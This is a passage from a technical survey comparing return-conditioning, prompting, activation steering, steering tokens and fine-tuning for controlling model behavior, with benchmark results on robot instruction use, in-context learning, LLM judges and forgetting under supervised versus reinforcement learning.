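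They also give an example in which the amount of data needed does grow extremely fast, even though each action has a certain outcome. A program starts by choosing one of two roads. On the good road, the right action earns a reward of 1 at each step, but the policy that collected the data takes it only 10 percent of the time. On the poor road, the right action earns 0.5, and the policy takes it half the time. A wrong action on either road ends the rewards.

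A return of 3 takes three right actions in a row on the good road, which has a 0.1 percent chance, and six on the poor road, which has about a 1.6 percent chance. A model asked for 3 therefore mostly takes the poor road, as it does for any other return the poor road can yield. It takes the good road only when asked for more than $H/2$, the most the poor road can yield. But the data-collecting policy gets such a return only about once in $10^{H/2}$ episodes, or once in ten billion for 20-step episodes.

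A method that learns the value of each action needs much less data. About one recording in 20 shows a rewarded action on the good road, and from a few of these the method can work out that repeating the action earns a reward of 1 every time.

Advantage-conditioning would also choose the wrong road here at first, because when the data-collecting policy makes the later decisions, the good road yields only about 0.11 on average and the poor road about 0.5.

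### Joining parts of different recordings

Stitching means combining the good parts of several recordings into a better run than any of them. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows how return-conditioning fails at stitching in a two-step game. At each step, the good action gives a reward of 1 and the bad action gives 0. One recording has the bad action and then the good one, and the other has them in the reverse order, so each has a total reward of 1. The best run takes the good action twice for a total of 2, and the data include both actions at both steps.

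A request for a return of 2 matches neither recording. Zhou and colleagues assume that the model then uses what it learned from recordings that passed through the same state. At the first step, both actions appear equally often with a return of 1, so the model picks the bad one half the time and cannot average more than 1.5. Extrapolation would not help, because nothing in the data links the good first action to a higher return.

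A value-learning method such as Q-learning works backward using

$$Q(s,a)=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. The best second action is worth 1. The good first action is therefore worth 1 + 1 = 2, and the bad one is worth 0 + 1 = 1. The maximum does the stitching, since it assumes the best known continuation from $s'$, whichever recording that came from.

That argument depends on an assumption about how the model generalizes, but a second example from Zhou and colleagues does not. Game A pays 1 for going right at the first step and 1 for going left at the second. Game B pays 1 for going left at either step. The recordings, which each earn 1, are left-left and right-right in game A, and left-right and right-left in game B.

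The labels, which give the return still to come, are identical in both games. At the first step, left and right each appear with a remaining return of 1. At the second, left appears with 1 and right with 0. A policy conditioned only on the current state and target must therefore choose the same first action in both games, although the correct first action differs between them. No network can fix this, because the labels no longer show which action earned the reward.

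Zhou and colleagues' repair is to create the missing recordings. They train one network to predict what the environment does and another to imitate the data, then run the two together to simulate new episodes. They keep only the simulated episodes that beat the best real one and train a return-conditioned policy on those. In a test maze, half of the recordings took a long detour to the goal, and the other half covered only the first part of a shortcut:

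| Method | Average return | Standard deviation (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Return-conditioning on simulated episodes | 91.5 | 7.1 |
| MOPO (learns values, uses simulation) | 77.9 | 41.9 |
| Best single recording | 71.8 | |
| Decision Transformer | 57.2 | 4.1 |
| Imitating the top 10 percent | 54.0 | 9.2 |
| CQL (learns values) | 34.8 | 24.9 |

As expected, Decision Transformer could not beat the best recording. CQL did even worse, and MOPO's results varied enormously between runs, so a method that can stitch in theory may not do so in practice. Zhou and colleagues suspect a known difficulty with value learning. Value learning fits a network to a long series of provisional values, and the network must be able to represent all of them, including ones more complicated than the final answer.

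The repair depends heavily on the simulator. In a task where a robot arm picks up an object and puts it in a tray, the method succeeded 48 percent of the time, but it never succeeded when a simpler network served as the simulator. Zhou and colleagues also leave open how to use the method in uncertain environments. Keeping only the episodes with record returns would favor those where the agent got lucky in simulation or the simulator made mistakes that helped it.

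### Instructions that the scene gives away

Some conditions are well within the training data and still have little effect, as with the advantage labels that some robot policies ignored. Ordinary instructions can also have little effect. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained one model with instructions and another without. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the model with instructions succeeded 47.8 percent of the time and the other 44.6 percent. With 50 attempts per task, a gap that small could be due to chance.

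This shows that a model could score about as well on this test without using its instructions, but it does not prove that the instructed model ignored them.

For an image $v$ and an instruction $\ell$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)=p(a\mid v)\,\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

People usually collect robot data by repeating one task in one scene. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the instruction can be predicted from the scene alone. It then adds no information about the action, so the training loss does not penalize a model for ignoring it. More generally, the information an instruction adds about the action is at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. This limit is 1 bit if two tasks are equally likely in a scene, but only about 0.08 bits if one of them accounts for 99 percent of the recordings.

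Tests in similar scenes hide the problem for the same reason. Lian and colleagues exposed it with LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks. Each scene has one task in three of the sets, but in the fourth, called Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear with several tasks.

| Task set | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
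| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The model with instructions clearly used them in the Goal set, where the training data gave it a reason to.

The problem also appears in new scenes. When Lian and colleagues trained on real-robot recordings and tested in a simulator that looked different, the model without instructions succeeded almost 0 percent of the time and the instructed model 55.2 percent, although their training losses had been fairly close (0.13 and 0.08, respectively).

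Guidance amplifies the difference that an instruction makes, so it cannot help when the model ignores the instruction completely. LangForce, a method from Lian and colleagues, tries to create that difference during training. It rewards the model when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the scene alone does. In the unfamiliar simulator, this raised the success rate from 55.2 to 66.5 percent, and the accompanying change in architecture explains only about 2 points of that gain. On a real robot arm, success at picking up a block of an unseen color rose from 2 in 30 attempts to 9 in 30.

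Results were worse on a harder test in *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used a version of LIBERO that either moves the objects or changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Two robot models, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time, so their high scores on the original tasks had depended on familiar combinations of scene and instruction. LangForce averaged 21 percent success with changed instructions but only 7 percent with moved objects, while a newer model, π0.5, averaged under 1 percent with changed instructions and about 20 percent with moved objects. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce makes the model rely too much on language and too little on images. Their own method first trains the part that produces movements on images alone, then adds language. It did best overall but averaged only 27 percent.

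Lian and colleagues consider better data the more fundamental solution. If people recorded several tasks in each scene, a model would need the instruction to determine which task to perform.

### Learning from the context or from training

With a language model, a developer can put new information in the context or fine-tune the model on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They either fine-tuned it on a set of invented facts or put the facts in its context, then asked questions that required some inference. (For the largest datasets, only an eighth of the documents went into the context.)

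One dataset described fictional celebrities in sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*." The test gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names. Accuracy was close to 100 percent with the data in context, but close to zero after fine-tuning, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. For some other celebrities, the training data gave the description before the name, and the fine-tuned model always chose those names, whatever the question.

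The other tests gave context a smaller and less consistent advantage:

- *Invented comparisons.* The model learned 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to reverse them. Context did better, but by less than with the celebrities.
- *Syllogisms.* From "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Context did much better.
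- *A web of related facts.* The model learned about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones. Context did moderately better overall. Fine-tuning handled some reversals, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. When the model knew only one fact about a category, context helped very little.

A smaller version of Gemini did worse with context than with fine-tuning on some of these tests, including syllogisms.

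Lampinen and colleagues then had the model write rephrasings of the facts in its context and inferences from them, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often worked as well as putting the facts in context, or better. The weights could evidently store the reversed facts, even though the model had not learned them from training on the original sentences.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reached a different result with 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters. They invented languages made of strings of digits or other symbols, with grammars the models could not have seen. After showing a model some valid strings, they checked whether it gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with one edit that broke the grammar. A score of 0.5 on their scale means guessing, and 1 is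 perfect.

Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in context, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Part of that gap comes from the different number of examples, but fine-tuning usually scored higher with equal numbers too, and its lead grew as the number of examples increased. In three models of about 7 billion parameters, using examples in context scored almost as high as fine-tuning.

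Ghosh and colleagues also changed one to five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on each new language without further training. Fine-tuning lost its advantage. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests require. Gemini could already reverse a comparison and needed only the facts, which context makes easy to use. The invented grammars required a model to learn new rules from examples, with little help from earlier training. Some of Lampinen and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made context much less effective. In a small experiment on an invented mathematical procedure, context did better with few examples, while fine-tuning kept improving as the number grew.

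"Out of distribution" also means different things in the two studies. The reversed fact follows logically from the original, so a good learner should get it right. But no learner could infer a changed grammar rule from strings that obey the old one, so it is unsurprising that neither method did well once several rules had changed. The studies used different models, prompts and scoring, and neither ran the other's test, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

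Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how preference fine-tuning generalizes. In theory, it has the same gap as a return-conditioned policy given a target that was absent from its training data. Its objective averages the reward and the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to the original, over the training prompts. A kind of prompt that never appears in training has no effect on this average, so any behavior on it is equally optimal.

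## How precisely does each method control a language model's behavior?

A developer may want to add a behavior, set its strength, combine it with other behaviors, or remove it. A method can do well at one of these and badly at another. In recent tests, prompting was usually the best way to add a topic to a model's replies, but activation steering was better at removing toxic language.

### Making a behavior appear

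*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on the same requests. Each request paired an instruction with an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that the model had to work into its reply. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The benchmark used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model.

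Another language model wrote the prompt for each concept. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 72 replies that contained the concept. Most of the activation methods used the same replies, along with 72 ordinary ones for contrast.

A language model then scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a reply with a zero on any of them gets 0.

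| Method | 2B model | 9B model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.715 | 1.074 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.741 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 0.676 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

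Prompting's lead comes almost entirely from the larger model, 9B. On the smaller one, it tied with LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues class as fine-tuning although it leaves the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning was too resource-intensive to run on more than 20 concepts, so its score is less certain. Prompting on the 9B model averaged only about half the maximum score, so a developer could not rely on it to produce a good reply every time.

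Wu and colleagues found that detecting a concept inside the model was much easier than making the model express it. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, was one of the best methods for detecting concepts, but it scored only 0.098 for steering when they added its direction to the activations.

The low score for sparse autoencoders was surprising because researchers had hoped to use them to steer models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature with the concept it seems to represent, then steer the model by turning up the feature for the concept they want.

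Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels caused much of the failure. AxBench had used labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead compared each feature's activity with the tags people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. On the 9B model, the selected features for several of the sites scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. They scored below prompting overall but came close to it on the presence of the concept, so most of the gap was in relevance and fluency.

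This is only a partial rebuttal. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and nobody retrained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests the tags are easier and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Choosing the best matches shows what the features can do, but a developer usually starts with a behavior and needs a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and recommend it for research rather than for products.

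### More specific requests

A request can be as loose as "be enthusiastic" or as strict as "use the word *hooray*". *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, which tests control at three levels of precision. Level 1 sets a general aim, such as high enthusiasm. Level 2 sets a way of pursuing it, such as celebratory emphasis, and level 3 requires a particular word or marker. The test covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight concepts in each area at each level.

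The table averages results over the areas and over three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The score is again the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency, but on a scale from 0 to 4. RePS trains a steering vector to favor replies that match the concept over replies that do not.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
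| Instruction | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference between average activations | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

At level 1, both vectors did about as well as a plain instruction. At level 3, the simple vector did barely better than no steering, while prompting worked as well as before. Xu and colleagues suggest this helps explain AxBench's results, since many of its concepts were narrow. They did not test any method that changes the weights, so SteerEval does not show how fine-tuning would handle strict requests.

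*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) offers a likely reason for the drop. The paper measured the difference between a model's activations on the same replies with and without a steering prompt. The prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token, which may be acceptable for setting a general mood but is a clumsy way to insert one word.

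They therefore trained a vector whose strength depends on the activation it changes. If $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$, the new activation is

$$h_i+\alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot h_i+b)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly it applies at each token, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. In the most successful version, training adjusts these at every layer to make the activations match those a prompt would produce.

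On AxBench's concepts for layer 20, this activation steering method scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. Activation steering can now do slightly better than prompting on this test, although the smaller model's replies became noticeably less relevant.

Activation steering did less well on instructions about format. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting produced the right format 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the best activation method. Each method scored higher on two of the four models tested. Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for "write in sections" can't specify that number.

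### Setting the strength

Users can adjust the strength of activation steering by multiplying the steering vector by any number. But in AxBench, every increase in strength made replies less relevant to the instruction. In SteerEval, the overall score peaked at moderate strengths, beyond which the loss of relevance and fluency outweighed the gain in expressing the concept.

A prompt has no such setting, apart from its wording. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, add one through contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of predictions from the same model. One set uses the developer's system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message), and the other uses a default such as "You are a helpful assistant." If $z_{\text{sys}}$ and $z_{\text{def}}$ are the model's raw scores for the next token under the two prompts, the sampler uses

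$$z_{\text{sys}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{sys}}-z_{\text{def}})$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary prompting. Larger values favor tokens that are more likely under the system prompt than under the default prompt. This method is the same as guidance with $w=1+\alpha$, except that it compares against a default prompt instead of no prompt.

Suppose a system prompt tells the model to play a six-year-old, a user asks for the melting point of iron, and the reply can begin in only two ways. Under the system prompt, the model gives the exact temperature with probability 0.80 and says "I don't know" with probability 0.20. Under the default prompt, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. The system prompt therefore multiplies the odds of "I don't know" by about 12. Setting $\alpha=1$ multiplies them by 12 again, which raises the probability from 20 to 75 percent, and $\alpha=2$ raises it to 97 percent.

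Dong and colleagues tried this on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These are some of the results for Qwen-2.5-14B:

| Measure | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math accuracy when told to be a weak student | 91.0% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| Math accuracy when told to be a strong student | 92.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| Distance from the requested reading level, in school grades | 3.36 | 2.09 | 1.78 |
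| Strict accuracy on format and length instructions | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |

With ordinary prompting, the model answered almost as accurately when playing a weak student as when playing a strong one. The strength setting $\alpha$ made a large difference on this task, but a developer who wanted a student with 60 percent accuracy would have to search for the right value between 0 and 1. The best value also depends on the task. For format and length instructions, $\alpha=1$ improved all five models' results by 1 to 8.5 percentage points, but with $\alpha=2$ four of the five did worse than with ordinary prompting.

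Extra strength can also push a behavior into places where nobody wanted it. One test told models to answer questions in a single field, such as medicine, and to refuse all others. As $\alpha$ went from 0 to 2, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for ordinary off-topic questions rose from 18 to 81 percent. But the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 99 to 44 percent. (Dong and colleagues describe acceptance as stable, which does not fit these figures.)

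Replacing the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behavior, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, largely solved this problem. The amplified difference then had more to do with staying on topic and less with refusing in general. At $\alpha=3$, Llama accepted 96 percent of legitimate questions and refused 63 percent of off-topic ones.

Amplifying a prompt also makes its exact wording matter less. Across five phrasings of the same format instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 57 to 64 percent with ordinary prompting and from 65 to 69 percent with amplification ($\alpha=1$).

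### Combining behaviors

A user might want an answer in German, in title case and between 70 and 90 words long. When a prompt lists these requirements, models often miss one of them. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained special input tokens to meet such combined requirements while keeping the model's weights fixed, a method closely related to prompt tuning.

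Each behavior gets its own token, which is a vector that the model receives as if it were a word. Training runs the same model twice. One run gets a question with a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish", and the other gets the question with the new token in place of the instruction. Training then adjusts the token to reduce

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid \text{question, instruction})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid \text{question, token})\big)$$

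until the token has nearly the same effect as the instruction. Several phrasings of each instruction take turns during training, so that the token captures what they have in common.

In a second stage, Radevski and colleagues froze the behavior tokens and trained a new "and" token. They placed it between pairs of behavior tokens, and it was trained to reproduce the effect of both instructions together. A penalty kept it from becoming similar to any one behavior token. Because the behavior tokens were frozen, the "and" token had to learn something about combining behaviors in general.

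The experiment covered 15 behaviors involving language, length, capitalization and number of sentences. The "and" token was trained on pairs drawn from 11 of these, leaving out the other four, which included German and title case. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every requirement at once. "New" combinations include at least one of the four held-out behaviors. Combinations of three are all new in another sense, because training used only pairs.

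| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
| Behavior tokens without "and" | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Behavior tokens with "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Tokens with "and", plus instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

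The new combinations of requirements are harder for every method, partly because some requirements conflict. For example, title case interferes with German capitalization rules. The tokens beat written instructions by about 5 percentage points on these combinations. A standard activation-steering method satisfied almost none of them and produced broken text.

The LoRA result is a weak test of fine-tuning. Radevski and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each behavior, using the same objective as for the tokens, and then merged the adapters. The adapters never trained on pairs of behaviors, but the "and" token did. The behavior tokens alone are a fairer comparison, and they tie with LoRA on familiar combinations but do much better on new ones. So separately trained tokens seem to combine better than separately trained weight changes, but a single adapter trained on many combinations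 might do much better than these merged ones.

The tokens' advantage over instructions also depends on the model. For Llama3-8B and Gemma3-4B, the tokens alone did slightly worse than instructions on new combinations. Using both beat instructions alone on all seven models tested. The largest gain was on Llama3-8B, where the success rate for three behaviors rose from 40 to 53 percent. With three behaviors, reordering the tokens changed the success rate more than reordering the instructions did.

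### Adding a behavior and removing one

AxBench only tested adding concepts. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) also tested removing them, using four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was tested in its base version, which had only learned to continue text, and its instruction-tuned version.

To test adding a concept, they chose 60 everyday ones, such as carrots and golf, and gave the models open-ended prompts like "Tell a story." For the prompting method, they used a sentence such as "You are a chatbot that specializes in carrots." To test removal, they gave the models prompts designed to produce toxic language and measured how much of it remained.

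Prompting and supervised fine-tuning added concepts more effectively than three activation-steering methods and kept the text more fluent. In base models, steering often succeeded only by making the model repeat itself. One model steered toward carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. However, all three activation-steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or fine-tuning did.

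Macocco and colleagues do not establish why. One possibility is that a prompt asking for polite language is counteracted by another prompt that invites the opposite, while a steering vector applies regardless of the prompt. Lowering toxicity is also easier than doing so while keeping the text useful, since a model that repeats a harmless phrase is not toxic. The study's fluency scores come from its tests of adding concepts, so the removal result does not show that the steered models gave better replies. Toxicity was also the only concept they tried to remove.

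Steering had much less effect on the instruction-tuned models. Their replies stayed fluent and relevant, but steering barely increased how often the concept appeared, though toxicity still fell somewhat. This weakness does not apply to every kind of steering, which matters because most deployed chatbots are instruction-tuned. All the models in SteerEval were instruction-tuned, and for loose requests, simple vectors worked about as well as a plain instruction. SteerEval searched for the best strength for each vector, and its requests concerned manner more often than subject matter. Either difference might explain the better results.

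The fine-tuning runs in this study were very small. Each used LoRA with rank 2, so the update to each weight matrix had only two independent directions. The training data consisted of 400 sentences for each concept and, for toxicity, 455 examples of a toxic prompt followed by a harmless continuation. The paper gives the length of training as 30 steps in one place and 30 epochs (full passes through the data) in another. Higher ranks did not help in a preliminary check on a few concepts, so the small size may not have mattered much for adding a concept. Learning to avoid toxicity in response to any prompt is a broader task, and a few hundred examples may be too few.

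Model size also affected the methods differently. Among the Qwen models, prompting became more effective at adding concepts as the models grew, while activation steering became less effective. Fine-tuning improved from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, then got worse at 14 billion. In AxBench, prompting also had a bigger advantage on the larger model. If the trend continues, prompting should have an even greater advantage in frontier models, which are far larger than any model in these comparisons.

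### What an LLM judge can measure

Most of these scores depend on one language model rating another's replies. Macocco and colleagues checked their judge model by scoring about 1,200 replies themselves, without knowing which method produced each one. Their scores matched the judge's about 84 percent of the time for both the presence of a concept and fluency, and 86 percent of the time for toxicity, on a smaller sample of 200.

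The judge and the human raters agreed on whether a reply followed its instruction in only 69 percent of cases. In many of the disagreements, the reply discussed the instruction instead of carrying it out. For instance, one model was asked to explain a belief and instead defined the word "belief". The judge usually counted such replies as successes, and the human raters did not. A judge that reliably identifies what a text mentions can therefore be less reliable at assessing whether the text does what someone asked.

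Judges also make mistakes about concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's judge gave a zero to some replies that matched the requested topic. Because AxBench combines scores with a harmonic mean, each such zero makes the reply's overall score zero. In a small trial with university students, they found no clear sign that the judge favored one steering method over another, but a trial that small could easily miss a bias.

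Simpler measures can replace a judge for some purposes. The usual automatic check on fluency is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model. In tests by Macocco and colleagues, perplexity did not correlate with the judge's fluency scores, because endless repetition is very predictable. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores. A program can also replace the judge in deciding whether the model complied with requirements it can check directly, such as the word counts and capital letters that Radevski and colleagues used.

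A three-point scale is also too coarse for some questions about control. It can show that a reply is enthusiastic, but not that it is half as enthusiastic as another. An average over sampled replies cannot establish that a behavior is gone. If one in 10,000 of a chatbot's replies contains an insult, a sample of 1,000 replies has about a 90 percent chance of containing none.

### Comparisons that include preference optimization

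The original AxBench, the tests by Macocco and colleagues, and the LoRA baseline for steering tokens all use supervised fine-tuning, without RLHF or DPO, so none of them tests the KL-penalized objective.

Later results on AxBench come closer. Heyman and Vandeputte report scores for adapters trained with RePS, the preference-style objective that SteerEval used for its vectors. These are for the layer-20 concepts:

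| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA, supervised | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| LoReFT, supervised | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 |

On the smaller model, preference training raised both adapters above prompting. On the larger 9B model, it made little difference and prompting stayed far ahead, so the use of supervised training doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning did poorly there. But RePS trains an adapter to prefer replies that express one named concept, which is much narrower than learning from people's overall judgments of quality.

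Radevski and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues that compared activation steering with DPO and in-context examples for controlling several behaviors at once. That study did not test plain instructions, which were the strongest existing method in Radevski and colleagues' own tests.

In the InstructGPT study, labelers usually preferred the model fine-tuned with RLHF to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. They judged the general quality of replies, so the result does not show which method is better at producing a particular behavior, adjusting its strength or combining it with others. A more direct test would fine-tune a model with RLHF, using the judge's concept score as the reward and a KL penalty, and compare it with the original model prompted for the same concept.

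## Which method better preserves the model's other capabilities?

Steering can reduce a model's capabilities in three ways. The model can lose skills unrelated to the steering, such as translation. It can give much the same answer every time where it used to give varied ones. It can also perform worse while a condition is active, even though it still has the skills it had before.

Conditioning cannot cause forgetting because it leaves the weights fixed. Deleting the prompt or switching off the steering vector restores exactly the original model. But conditioning can still impair other capabilities while it is active. For example, a model prompted to give one-word answers may fail at long calculations because it can no longer write out the steps, even though its math skills are intact.

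Fine-tuning has no such guarantee unless the developer reloads the old weights, which also removes the new behavior.

### Why fine-tuning makes a model forget

A model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that improves its chemistry answers also changes its answers to unrelated questions. If the training data contain no such questions, the loss does not correct those changes.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a very simple model that mixes an old behavior with a new one, where training can adjust their shares. Supervised training only on examples of the new behavior drives the old one's share to zero, even though the model could represent it perfectly. If a tenth of the examples show the old behavior, its share settles at a tenth. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty barely disturbs the old behavior, but this is partly by construction,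 because its target includes that behavior.

In 2022, InstructGPT's developers reported that after RLHF, their model did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss they called an "alignment tax." Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF updates removed much of this loss.

Other remedies restrict how the weights change. Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. LoRA limits an update to a few independent directions (a low rank), and Ostermann and colleagues report that it matches or exceeds full fine-tuning on many tasks. But a low-rank update can still be large and can change answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have recently focused more on how much the model's outputs change than on how much its weights do.

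### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on answers it has just generated. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

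To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. Old skills stayed nearly unchanged as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but declined with supervised fine-tuning. The decline was sharpest in the math experiment, where even small gains in the new skill came with large losses in old ones.

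The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the tuned model, measured on the *new* task. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this more thoroughly on a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it to answer with any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, then checked how well it still recognized clothing. KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent.

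Two training methods can make a model equally accurate but move it different distances from the original. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30 percent of the time and with a diagram 10 percent of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives 75 percent algebra and 25 percent diagrams, which is 0.92 nats from the original. If a teacher's examples all use diagrams, supervised training pulls the model toward 100 percent diagrams, which is 2.30 nats from the original.

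Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy nearest the original. This is the original model conditioned on being correct, so here training approximates a hard condition. (The theorem measures the divergence from the tuned model to the original, while the best predictor of forgetting measures it in the other direction. The first direction did almost as well as a predictor, explaining 93 percent.)

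Shenfeld and colleagues ran two further experiments that support the explanation. In the digit task, supervised training on the correct labels that would move the network least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, a model trained on its own correct answers, without penalties for wrong ones, retained old skills about as well as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A method that penalized wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own answers rather than from penalizing mistakes.

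### Later tests of this explanation

Some later results agree. *GFT* (2026) reports that supervised training on math moved a 1.5-billion-parameter model furthest from its original state and made it worse at simpler word problems. Training with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Shenfeld and colleagues used, kept the model close to its original state and largely preserved its ability to solve those problems.

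However, training a model on its own answers is not always enough to preserve its other capabilities. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studies self-distillation, where the model generates the answers but a teacher version of the same model supplies a target for each token. Those targets generally change the model more than a reward for the whole answer would, so the theory predicts more forgetting.

Supervised fine-tuning can also preserve other capabilities fairly well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used demonstrations from a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly, probably because the smaller Qwen model already resembled its teacher. On a difficult science test outside its training data, the smaller Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

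Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget a great deal when they learn one task after another. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy in percent. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

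| Training method | Each task, right after training on it | All five tasks, at the end | Eleven outside benchmarks, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 59.5 |
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Both standard reinforcement-learning methods lowered scores on the outside benchmarks by 6 to 9 points, while supervised training lowered them by almost 15. This contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning causes no forgetting, but is consistent with the finding that it causes less forgetting than supervised training.

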